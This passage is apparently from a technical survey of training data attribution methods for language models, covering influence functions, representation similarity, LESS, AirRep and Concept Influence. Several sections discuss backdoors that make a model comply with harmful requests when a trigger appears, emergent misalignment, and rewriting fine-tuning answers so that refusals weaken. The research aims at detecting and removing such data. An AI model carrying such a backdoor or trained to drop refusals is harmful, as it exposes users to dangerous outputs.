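The second task uses three datasets with known classes: sentences expressing one of five emotions, sentences transformed in one of ten ways (such as reversing the words), and arithmetic problems built from ten templates. The third task uses backdoors, where a trigger phrase at the end of a harmful request makes the model comply instead of refusing. The expected examples are those with the same trigger. In the table, the columns for gradient scores give the highest accuracy and the highest coverage that any of the three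 gradient scores achieved.

| Accuracy / coverage (%) | Llama2, RepSim | Llama2, gradient scores | Mistral, RepSim | Mistral, gradient scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 88.5 / 48.0 | 33.2 / 27.5 | 92.2 / 72.9 | 43.8 / 26.1 |
| Transformations | 100 / 98.3 | 39.0 / 24.4 | 100 / 98.8 | 54.1 / 28.2 |
| Arithmetic | 100 / 100 | 99.0 / 85.2 | 100 / 100 | 96.0 / 74.9 |
| One trigger | 100 / 99.9 | 73.0 / 76.0 | 100 / 98.3 | 82.0 / 78.9 |
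| Three triggers | 100 / 99.1 | 52.0 / 35.4 | 100 / 94.6 | 39.0 / 28.3 |
| Five triggers | 100 / 91.3 | 42.6 / 26.9 | 95.7 / 88.9 | 20.0 / 19.3 |

RepSim's coverage was almost perfect for categories whose members share a template or phrase. It was much lower for emotions, the only one of these categories whose members share no fixed wording. The backdoor task was especially easy for a score based on the end of a text, because the triggers came last in the prompt and the answers to different triggers began differently.

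To test whether the selected examples matter, Li and colleagues pooled the top-ranked ones for all test prompts and fine-tuned new models on these smaller sets. For emotions and transformations, models trained on RepSim's sets did better than models trained on sets chosen by the gradient scores. For arithmetic, the sets from all four methods worked as well as the full training set. But a method that ranks the same few examples highest for every prompt will produce a small and unbalanced pool, so the test partly measures how varied each method's selections are. It also doesn't compare the selected sets with random sets of the same size.

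### Category membership as a stand-in for influence

The main objection to these experiments is that they count any training example from the same category as the test prompt as influential. This is the identical class test again, which similarity search passes by design. For example, the arithmetic data has 90 training problems per template. Removing one would leave 89 that teach the same calculation, so its influence must be close to zero, yet all 90 count as correct answers.

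The objection is weaker for the harmful data, because those examples as a group did cause the behaviour. Llama2 complied with harmful requests after training on the mixed set, but almost never did after training on harmless data alone. But this evidence concerns all 20 harmful examples together, so coverage is the appropriate metric. RepSim found half of them on one model and a sixth on the other.

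Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the link between category and influence by retraining. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction or fact, to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. They then ranked the training data with three gradient methods. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact. A method can therefore score lower on a category test because it found text that did help the model.

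In *LoRIF* (2026), a language model judged RepSim's top results on OLMo-3-7B to be more relevant than those of LoGra, a method that compares compressed gradients. But RepSim scored much lower on a tail-patch test, which trains the model a little further on a retrieved example and measures the effect on the query.

### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues offer three reasons why influence functions did so badly. One is that the inverse Hessian contributes almost nothing. According to their theorem, if $\lambda$ is the damping constant on the Hessian's diagonal and the rank of $H$ is far below the number of parameters, then

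$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I,$$

and the influence function becomes Grad-Dot times a constant.

A low-rank Hessian isn't enough for that. The damped inverse multiplies the component of a gradient along a direction of curvature $h$ by $1/(h+\lambda)$. A low-rank Hessian has no curvature in most directions, so the factor there is $1/\lambda$. But under the usual approximation of the Hessian for a model trained with cross-entropy, training gradients have no component in those directions, so those directions can't affect the score.

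Suppose a model has a million parameters, with a curvature of 9.9 in one direction, 0.1 in a second and zero in all the others, so its Hessian has rank two. In the two curved directions, the test gradient is $(1, 1)$ and two training examples have gradients $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Grad-Dot gives the examples scores of 3 and 1. With the damped inverse and $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are $3/10 = 0.3$ and $1/0.2 = 5$, so the order is reversed.

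The proof expands the inverse as a series in $H/\lambda$, which converges only if every curvature is smaller than $\lambda$. The proof does not use the rank. The theorem's error term, $\lVert H\rVert/\lambda^2$, is small compared with $1/\lambda$ only when the damping $\lambda$ is much larger than the largest curvature. Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with random matrices, not with Hessians from their fine-tuned models.

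They do have evidence that curvature made little difference to their scores. On Mistral, LiSSA and Grad-Dot never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points in any of the nine settings. However, they ran LiSSA for only ten updates, while Koh and Liang had used 5,000 on handwritten digits. After ten updates, LiSSA multiplies a direction of curvature $h$ (damping included) by

$$1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots + (1-h)^{10}.$$

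For curvatures of 0.01 and 0.001, LiSSA gives 10.5 and 10.9 when stopped this early, while the true inverse gives 100 and 1,000. LiSSA therefore treats all the flatter directions alike and would resemble Grad-Dot even if the true inverse did not.

The same research group later measured how much an accurate inverse changes the rankings. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings from a single gradient step with rankings from the inverse Hessian. Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, was 0.04 for a logistic regression on images of clothing and 0.06 for a small convolutional network, so the inverse Hessian reordered the examples almost completely in these models. The similar scores on Llama2 and Mistral therefore show that the approximations added little, but it is still unknown what a better approximation would do.

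The second explanation is that fine-tuning never settles at a minimum. Li and colleagues computed the scores at successive checkpoints and found that RepSim was accurate throughout, while the gradient scores were poor and fluctuated. The explanation is plausible because the gradients of well-fitted examples shrink towards zero late in training, so the ranking then depends on the examples the model still fits badly. If so, adding up gradient products over several checkpoints should help, and it often did in the 2026 experiments described below.

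The third explanation, which they call the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2 on harmful data moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and destroyed its safety, while fine-tuning on harmless data moved them just as far and left its safety intact.

But an influence function multiplies the parameter movement an example causes by the gradient of the test loss, so the movement's direction matters as well as its length. Movements of equal length can have different directions. The two fine-tuned models ended up 0.18 apart, which puts their two movements nearly at right angles. A narrower and stronger version of the argument is that the score tracks the loss on one particular answer, which may be a poor measure of the behaviour someone cares about.

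### Later tests by the same group

The 2024 experiments used only unnormalised gradient scores, although Grad-Cos and relative influence had already done far better than their unnormalised versions on small classifiers. A follow-up, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), included LESS, which adjusts gradients using the Adam optimiser's statistics and compares them by cosine. Its new tasks were to find 250 harmful examples among 5,000, backdoored examples that made up 5% of the data, and 100 factual errors among 1,000 examples. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B and includes one of the two sets of factual errors, in which the symbol for sodium replaced the one for silver.

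| Correct among the top ten (%) | Harmful | Backdoored | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 3.5 | 2.3 | 97.5 |
| DataInf | 0.4 | 3.0 | 94.6 |
| TracIn | 33.9 | 6.0 | 93.7 |
| LESS | 97.8 | 24.2 | 55.1 |
| RepT | 99.3 | 100 | 98.6 |
| Chance | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Lack of normalisation explains much of the earlier failure on harmful data. A language model's gradient is an average over the tokens of the response, so short responses tend to have larger gradients and rank higher by dot product. Cosine similarity removes this effect by normalising the gradients. LESS was still less accurate further down the ranking, with 55.6% correct among the top 100, and it helped little in detecting backdoors, where clean and poisoned examples have nearly the same text.

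On factual errors, the influence function did very well and beat LESS in five of six comparisons across models and datasets. So how well influence functions work on language models depends on the task. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) also describes their results as varying.

RepT, the group's own method, joins two vectors from one layer: the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. It compares the joined vectors by cosine similarity. Comparing hidden states is a form of representation similarity, and the gradient adds information about how the model's state would have to change to produce the given answer. In tests on harmful data, the two vectors together outperformed either alone. RepT took 0.37 hours on Llama2-7B, against 20.11 for the influence function, and stored 14 kilobytes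 per example. The follow-up didn't include RepSim among its baselines, so it is unclear how well similarity alone would have done.

In the 2026 experiments, the group fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions with worked explanations, after corrupting the answer in 500 and the explanation in another 500. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 here for a random one. RepSim scored 0.100 on wrong answers and 0.102 on wrong explanations. The corrupted examples looked like all the others, so similarity again lacked the information needed to find them.

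The researchers then multiplied the similarity by a training signal (how the training example's loss pushes the model's output) and a behaviour signal (how the behaviour changes with that output). These signals correspond to the residuals in the formula for a linear output layer. Neither signal helped by itself, but using both raised the scores to 0.984 and 0.509. The scores also depended on the layer, with the last layer reaching only 0.320 and 0.116.

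The researchers also built a backdoor that works only in certain contexts. The training data had 500 poisoned examples and 500 harmless ones that contained the trigger in other contexts. For each method, they deleted the 500 examples it ranked highest and fine-tuned again, which is a more direct test than checking the category of the top-ranked examples.

| Qwen3-8B, conditional backdoor | Detection score | Harmless trigger examples in the top 500 (%) | Backdoor success after deletion (%) |
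|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.492 | 21.2 | 56.8 |
| Grad-Dot, answer logit | 0.221 | 6.3 | 79.5 |
| TracIn, loss on full response | 0.481 | 2.9 | 56.3 |
| TracIn, answer logit | 0.872 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Random | 0.105 | 10.2 | 80.9 |
| All poisoned examples | – | 0 | 5.0 |

RepSim selected twice as many harmless examples containing the trigger as chance would, because those examples share the trigger with the test prompt. TracIn was the best method when it tracked the answer's logit (the model's raw score for the answer token) instead of the loss on the whole response. Deleting the examples it selected worked nearly as well as deleting all the poisoned examples.

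The ranking varies by model, though. On Llama-3.1-8B, RepSim had a detection score of 0.626 and TracIn with the answer logit had 0.464, while on Gemma-2-9B RepSim had 0.258 and TracIn 0.855. RepSim's results also varied widely between training seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.28 on Qwen3-8B, so a single run could have greatly overstated or understated its performance. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) reports low agreement between gradient scores and scores based on a model's internal states, across seven LoRA-tuned models.

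### Concept Influence

A single harmful answer is a poor query for harmful behaviour in general, because it also has a topic and a vocabulary. In one example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. For this answer, the influence function pointed to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

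Kowal and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, replace the loss on the answer with the strength of a concept inside the model. They represent the concept by a vector $v$ in one layer, such as a direction that separates "evil" responses from ordinary ones. If $a(x)$ is the layer's activation for an input, the concept's strength is $v^\top a(x)$, and up to sign the score of a training example $z$ is

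$$\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

This takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function. To obtain something faster, they simplify it step by step. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix and applying the chain rule gives

$$v^\top M\, \nabla_{a} L(z), \qquad M = J_{\text{test}}\,J_z^\top,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters. They next replace $M$ with the identity as well, which removes the test input from the formula. What remains is the alignment between $v$ and the gradient of the training loss at that layer. They approximate this gradient by the difference between the activation for the training answer $y$ and the activation for the answer $y'$ that the model would have given by itself:

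$$\text{Projection Difference} = v^\top\big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big].$$

Leaving out the model's own answer gives the simplest version:

$$\text{Vector Filter} = v^\top a(x, y).$$

This is the dot-product form of representation similarity, with a concept vector in place of the test example's representation. Like plain similarity, it can give a high score to an example that would teach the model nothing new. Projection Difference partly corrects this, because subtracting $y'$ is roughly like computing a residual.

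Kowal and colleagues call both scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence, which is a stronger claim than they justify. The matrix $M$ describes how strongly training on one input affects the activations for another, and the only reason they give for treating it as close to the identity is that this saves computation.

| Method | Seconds for 1,000 training examples | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
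| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4× |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2× |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0× |
| Influence function | 1,161 | – |

The speedup of over 20 times in FAR.AI's summary therefore refers to the Vector Filter. The timings exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real speedup is larger.

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. Half of each dataset was benign. They ranked the examples, deleted the highest or lowest, fine-tuned again, and had a language model rate the results for "evil" or sycophancy from 0 to 100. This measures the effect of a group of examples directly, without assuming that all the bad ones matter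 equally.

On Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence changed the "evil" score more effectively than the influence function on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave a score of about 1, while a small subset with the highest influence gave about 10. The two fast methods beat the influence function on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembles the behaviour being rated. On arithmetic, where wrong sums don't resemble malice, the Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely and Projection Difference became less reliable. For sycophancy, Projection Difference worked best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract what the model would have said anyway.

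The comparison favours the methods that use a vector, but some of their advantage may come from a better description of the target. Researchers usually compute such a vector from many responses with and without the trait, while the influence function's query consisted of only a few of the model's own answers. An ordinary similarity search using the average representation of several "evil" answers would have helped to separate the effect of the description from that of the method, but it wasn't one of the four tested.

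Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the full English dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the Vector Filter ranked as safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but with an "evil" score of 0.8. No other method did better at any subset size. The Vector Filter, a dot product that does not use gradients, curvature or the model's own answers, was thus both the best and the fastest method on this dataset, where harmful examples are openly toxic.

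## Predicting the results of retraining a language model

Category tests and deletion tests use only the top-ranked examples. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whole rankings with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the correlation between a method's predictions and the results of many retrainings. Similarity between ordinary representations did far worse than gradient scores on three of the four datasets. AirRep, the paper's text encoder trained for attribution, did best on all four, although it also compares texts by a dot product.

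Sun and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. FLAN covers 66 language tasks, Alpaca contains instructions answered by an OpenAI model, Tulu mixes 12 instruction datasets, and SafeRLHF contains answers labelled safe or unsafe. They drew 100 random subsets of 1,000 examples from each dataset, fine-tuned the model on each subset for two epochs, and recorded its loss on every test example. The predicted result for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores, except for AirRep, which uses a weighted average. The table gives the LDS times 100.

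| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer hidden states | 896 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.89 | 11.94 | 3.86 |
| GTE-Small text embedding | 384 | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 | 7.65 |
| TF-IDF | – | 2.52 | 7.24 | 5.24 | 24.94 | 9.98 |
| TracIn | 18,432 | 14.75 | 9.21 | 10.75 | 10.60 | 11.33 |
| LoGra, small | 1,152 | 13.32 | 6.87 | 10.16 | 24.76 | 13.78 |
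| LESS | 8,192 | 16.40 | 9.59 | 13.02 | 25.63 | 16.16 |
| DsDm | 18,432 | 19.67 | 12.15 | 14.31 | 25.94 | 18.02 |
| LoGra, large | 18,432 | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
| AirRep | 384 | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 | 26.23 |

The first row uses the average of Qwen's last-layer vectors over all the tokens of a text. GTE-Small is a general-purpose embedding model with 30 million parameters that doesn't use Qwen. LoGra compresses each gradient, multiplies it by $H^{-1/2}$ and scales it to length 1, so the dot product of two of these vectors is a compressed relative influence function. DsDm uses the Fisher matrix instead of LoGra's estimate of the Hessian. The TracIn row uses a single checkpoint and gradients scaled to length 1, which makes it a compressed Grad-Cos.

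The gradient methods may have been at a disadvantage. For every dataset except FLAN, Sun and colleagues took the gradients from a model fine-tuned on UltraChat, a collection of chat dialogues, rather than on the dataset they were testing.

Curvature matters here, unlike in the experiments on BERT and on harmful fine-tuning data. With the same number of stored values, LoGra averages 18.45 and the compressed Grad-Cos 11.33. *LoRIF* reports a similar result from a separate test on GPT-2 small, an older model with 124 million parameters. The test used 100 random halves of a Wikipedia corpus, with five models trained on each half and averaged. On the same scale as the table, Grad-Dot scored 6, LoGra 31, and influence functions with the EK-FAC approximation 39. Similarity of last-layer representations scored 1 but was the fastest, taking 0.15 seconds for 487 queries, compared with about 3.5 minutes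 for LoGra and 20 hours for EK-FAC.

One likely reason for the difference is that each prediction is a sum of many scores, so a direction shared by most gradients can dominate the sum unless the inverse Hessian shrinks that direction.

### The exception on SafeRLHF

GTE-Small scores 26.80 on SafeRLHF, nearly the same as the large version of LoGra (26.82), but on FLAN it scores only 0.92, compared with 19.75 for LoGra. GTE-Small's average of 7.65 across the four datasets therefore comes almost entirely from SafeRLHF, and its average on the other three is 1.3.

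Perhaps similarity does well when the subsets differ mainly in one coarse property that the embedding captures. In SafeRLHF, that property is probably the share of unsafe answers. Training on a subset with more unsafe answers should lower the loss on an unsafe test answer and raise it on a safe one. Any score that separates safe from unsafe text could then predict part of the result without information about the model. TF-IDF, which only compares words, scores 25 on SafeRLHF, compared with an average of 5 on the other datasets.

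This explanation is an inference that Sun and colleagues didn't test, though they could have by keeping the share of unsafe answers equal in every subset. They did run a version of the identical class test, using the task as the label on FLAN, the source dataset on Tulu, and whether the answer is safe on SafeRLHF.

| Same label (%) / LDS | FLAN | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small | 50.6 / 0.9 | 76.6 / 1.1 | 90.6 / 26.8 |
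| LoGra, small | 71.6 / 13.3 | 76.6 / 10.2 | 78.0 / 24.8 |
| LoGra, large | 85.4 / 19.8 | 86.0 / 14.9 | 83.2 / 26.8 |
| AirRep | 86.4 / 21.1 | 88.2 / 15.1 | 87.2 / 46.1 |

The first and last columns fit the explanation. GTE-Small is the best of the four at matching safety labels and the worst at matching FLAN's tasks, probably because two texts on the same topic can belong to different tasks. The Tulu results don't fit, because GTE-Small matches the source dataset exactly as often as the small LoGra but its LDS is about a ninth as high. Something besides the safety label must also matter on SafeRLHF, since AirRep matches the label less often than GTE-Small and still has a much higher LDS.

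The closest to a direct test is the emergent-misalignment experiment by Kowal and colleagues, where the dot product with an "evil" direction worked better when the bad half of the data resembled the behaviour. This supports the general idea, but they deleted top-ranked examples and did not predict results for random subsets.

### Training an encoder on retraining results

AirRep learns its representations from the outcomes of 10,000 small fine-tunings. To produce them, Sun and colleagues repeated the following procedure 100 times:

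1. Draw 10,000 validation examples and 100,000 training examples from a large dataset.
2. Draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 from the training examples.
3. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B on each subset and record its loss on every validation example.

This gives 100 million losses. For each validation example $x$, they subtract the average loss over the 100 models from each model's loss, divide by the variance and flip the sign. The result, $r_i$, is high if subset $S_i$ helped with $x$ more than the other subsets did.

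The encoder starts out as GTE-Small with an extra projection matrix on top, and turns each text into 384 numbers. Write $s_i = \text{Enc}(x)^\top \text{Enc}(z_i)$ for the dot product between the test example and training example $z_i$. The score of a whole subset is

$$f(x,S) = \sum_{i\in S} \alpha_i\, s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp|s_i|}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp|s_j|}.$$

Sun and colleagues call this attention-based pooling. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and examples with large positive or negative scores get most of the weight. Suppose one example in a subset of 1,000 has a score of 6 and the rest have 0. The plain average would be 0.006, which small errors in the other 999 scores could easily hide. With attention-based pooling, the one relevant example gets 29% of the weight and the subset's score is 1.7.

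Training then compares subsets in pairs. For every pair in which $S_i$ helped more than $S_j$, the loss includes the term

$$-w_{ij}\,\log \sigma\big(f(x,S_i) - f(x,S_j)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The term is small when the encoder already scores $S_i$ well above $S_j$. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the measured gap $r_i - r_j$, capped at 5. Gaps below 0.1 get no weight, because randomness in the fine-tuning could have put those two subsets in either order. Sun and colleagues trained one encoder on FLAN and another on UltraChat, and kept all evaluation data out of the training.

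For a single training example the weight is 1, so AirRep's score is the dot product of two vectors. Its success therefore shows that ordinary embeddings do poorly because of what they encode. An embedding model trained for search places texts on the same subject close together, whereas AirRep learns to do this for texts that help a model learn one another. Training the encoder with plain averaging instead of attention raised the average LDS from 7.65 to 19.82, above LoGra's 18.45 with a forty-eighth of the storage, and attention added another 6.41.

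In a fact-tracing test in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), last-layer similarity was likewise poor, in every setting tried, at retrieving the documents from which a model had learned invented facts.

Sun and colleagues also added attention to GTE-Small and LoGra without retraining them, saw only marginal gains, and concluded that the weighting has to be learned. The test is weak evidence of that for LoGra, though. LoGra's vectors have length 1, so its scores lie between −1 and 1, and the largest weight can be at most 2.7 times the smallest unless the scores are rescaled first. In the example above, a score of 1 instead of 6 would give the relevant example 0.3% of the weight. AirRep can learn longer vectors, which allow more uneven weights.

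AirRep also had an advantage over the gradient scores because its training objective is close to the LDS itself. That is a fair way to build a predictor of retraining results, but AirRep's lead over LoGra in LDS doesn't mean it is equally far ahead at other tasks. In the same-label test, it leads the large LoGra by only one to four points.

### Group influence

Adding up individual scores assumes that examples don't interact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case where this fails. There are four groups of training examples, and the model succeeds only if its training data includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. All four groups play the same role, so they should get equal scores. The sum for groups 1 and 2 is therefore the same as for groups 1 and 3, although only the second pair leads to success.

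Influence functions can take some interaction into account. Removing a set of examples changes the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and the usual formula ignores the change in curvature. Sun and colleagues extend earlier work on this to higher orders. With $\phi(z) = H^{-1/2}g(z)$, the second-order estimate of a group's effect is, up to sign,

$$\phi(x)^\top \sum_{i\in S}\Big[c_1 + c_2\,\phi(z_i)^\top \sum_{j\in S}\phi(z_j)\Big]\phi(z_i),$$

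where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the sizes of the group and the dataset. The second term in the brackets measures how far an example's gradient agrees with those of the rest of the group. Removing all ten near-copies of a sarcastic review, for example, also removes the resistance they gave one another, so the effect is larger than the sum of ten small ones. For a group of one, the term is the counterpart of leverage in a linear model.

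Sun and colleagues describe AirRep's attention as a simplified version of this formula, but the formula weights an example by how it relates to the rest of the group, while AirRep weights it by how it relates to the test case. In AirRep, the other members affect an example's weight only because all the weights must add up to 1. The group score is therefore a weighted average of individual scores. It can never exceed the highest individual score, and two groups with the same individual scores always get the same prediction. If AirRep gave the groups in the four-group example equal scores, it would fail there just as a sum does.

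Attention probably helps because its weights suppress noise. Sun and colleagues observed that each test example relies on only a few training examples and that the others add noise.

### Speed, transfer and training cost

Once trained, AirRep is about 80 times faster than the large LoGra, because it needs only a forward pass through a small encoder. It also works for models it wasn't trained on. Sun and colleagues trained the encoder on outcomes from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and it predicted the results for Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters about as well as the best gradient methods. On LLaMA-1B, a model from a different family, it beat LoGra even when LoGra used LLaMA-1B's own gradients.

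Transfer makes AirRep practical, but it also limits what its scores can show. The encoder's only input is the text of the examples, so two models fine-tuned on the same data will get identical attributions, even if only one of them has learned a shortcut. AirRep seems to have learned which texts generally help a language model with which others. This is useful for choosing data, but less useful for explaining why a particular model made a mistake.

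The 10,000 fine-tunings took about 20 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and training the encoder took another 5 hours on eight processors, for a total of roughly 200 processor-hours. Sun and colleagues calculate that AirRep makes up for the time spent on its training after processing about 475,000 examples, when it and LoGra have both used 5.6 processor-hours. With 24 hours, AirRep could process over 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million.

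The break-even figure is for a much smaller training run, just large enough for AirRep to overtake the small LoGra, which averages 13.78. The threshold is far higher for the full AirRep, which averages 26.23. LoGra handles about 85,000 examples per processor-hour, so it could score about 17 million in the time needed to train the full version. Anyone who can reuse the published encoder doesn't need to do this training.

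### What random subsets can and can't test

Even AirRep's predictions are weak. Its average of 26.23 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.26, and LoGra's average corresponds to 0.18. Part of the shortfall may be noise, because Sun and colleagues fine-tuned only one model per subset, and two runs on identical data give different losses.

But noise doesn't always explain low scores. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared several methods with 400 retrainings. EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.257, and TrackStar, which compresses its gradients, reached 0.184. MAGIC, which records the training run and traces the test loss back through every step to the weight of each training example, reached 0.983. The retraining results were therefore almost perfectly predictable, and the faster methods scored low because of their approximations. But MAGIC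 has to carry out the training itself, so applying it to a finished model requires repeating the run. The software makes training deterministic, which removes a source of noise that Sun and colleagues' fine-tunings may have had.

Random subsets also test a different part of the ranking from the top, which is the part people read. A subset of 1,000 examples from FLAN's 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of the ten examples most relevant to a given test case. A method could put the right ten first, order the rest at random, and still get an LDS near zero. This may be one reason similarity can retrieve good examples and still predict the results of retraining badly. Schoenegger and Roth similarly suggest that methods of different kinds may perform alike in practice because they agree on which of two examples matters more, without agreeing on the full ranking.

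It can't be the only reason. In the GPT-2 test in *LoRIF*, each subset contained half of the data, and therefore half of the top ten on average, but last-layer similarity still scored almost zero.

The same paper also measured the effect of removing individual examples. It removed 50 randomly chosen sequences, one at a time, from a training set of 1,024 and repeated everything with 50 random seeds to average out the noise, which took 2,550 training runs. The measured effects had a correlation of 0.36 with LoGra's scores and 0.40 with those of LoRIF, the paper's own compressed influence function. Gradient scores thus carry some information about single examples, at least in a tiny training set. The test didn't include similarity.

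All of this concerns small models. Sun and colleagues tested fine-tuning only, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Reweighting and rewriting influential examples

A score that predicts losses on random subsets may still be a poor guide to which examples to change. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* that deleting or upweighting examples selected by influence functions often has little advantage over doing the same to random examples. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to find the training examples that most influenced abstention, which means declining to answer an unanswerable question. They then changed 2.5% of the data and retrained, keeping the order of the examples fixed.

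Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights didn't help. Replacing the answers in the same examples worked much better. When Luo and colleagues replaced the answers with abstentions in examples predicted to encourage abstaining, the share of unanswerable questions that OLMo2-1B declined rose from 35% to 43%. It rose to 49% when they used examples predicted to discourage abstaining, and to 39% when they used random examples.

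They repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Higher scores are safer, and the model trained on the unmodified data scored 0.841.

| Examples changed | Deleted | Weight doubled | Answers rewritten to refuse | Answers rewritten to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to strengthen refusal | 0.825 | 0.816 | 0.859 | 0.416 |
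| Predicted to weaken refusal | 0.825 | 0.863 | 0.838 | 0.584 |
| Random | 0.806 | 0.853 | 0.844 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the examples that should have strengthened refusal gave the lowest score in that column, and doubling the weight of the others gave the highest. Deleting either group gave the same result. Only rewriting the answers to comply had a large effect, and choosing the examples by influence made that effect larger.

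Influence estimates predict the effect of reweighting an example's original answer. Rewriting the answer changes the example's gradient, so the success of rewriting doesn't confirm those estimates, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Their result suggests that influence functions can identify the prompts where a model's behaviour is open to change even when they estimate the effect of the existing answers badly.

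Influence-based deletion can work, however. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the 10% of training tokens that contributed most to a 7-billion-parameter model's performance on biosecurity questions. Retraining without them raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. They used a more accurate method than EK-FAC, removed a larger share of the data and measured loss instead of behaviour. Any of these differences could explain the different outcome.

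Luo and colleagues also chose examples by representation similarity, using the dot product with a direction that separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Rewriting these examples to discourage abstention worked about as well as rewriting the influential ones, but rewriting them to encourage abstention added little, probably because many already contained an abstention. The dot product found the right kind of question, but like the Vector Filter, it can't show whether the model would learn anything more from an example.

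## Selecting training data, filtering toxic data and tracing facts

An attribution score can be useful in practice even if it measures influence badly. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared RepSim, BM25, Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos (which the paper calls Grad-Sim), LESS, DataInf and EK-FAC on selecting training data, filtering toxic examples and tracing facts, though not every method was run on every task. RepSim in this paper is the cosine between two texts' last-layer hidden states, each taken at the text's last token.

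### Choosing fine-tuning data with gradients

Suppose someone wants a language model to answer questions in Bengali. They have one worked example and a pool of several hundred thousand instructions with answers, on all sorts of subjects, and can train on only a few thousand of them. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, pick the ones whose training steps would most reduce the loss on the worked example. The method has four steps:

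1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each.
2. At every checkpoint, compute each candidate's gradient, convert it into the step that the optimiser would take, and project the result onto 8,192 random directions.
3. Compare these vectors with the projected gradients of the target examples.
4. Train the model on the 5% of candidates with the highest scores.

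The conversion matters because most language models train with the Adam optimiser, which doesn't simply follow the gradient. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and another, $v$, of its square, and moves the parameter in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$. Parameters whose gradients are usually large therefore move less than the raw gradient suggests. If $m_i(z)$ and $v_i(z)$ are these averages after a step on candidate $z$ at checkpoint $i$, the score is

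$$\text{LESS}(z_{\text{test}}, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i\, \cos\!\big(g_i(z_{\text{test}}),\, \Gamma_i(z)\big), \qquad \Gamma_i(z) = \frac{m_i(z)}{\sqrt{v_i(z)+\epsilon}},$$

where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This is TracIn with Adam's step in place of the training gradient and a cosine in place of the dot product. As before, the cosine stops short answers from ranking too high.

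Xia and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on examples selected from a pool of 270,000. They tested it on exam questions (MMLU), questions in nine languages (TyDiQA) and reasoning puzzles (BBH).

| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270,000 examples | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% chosen by BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| 5% chosen by last-token hidden states | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
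| 5% chosen by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |

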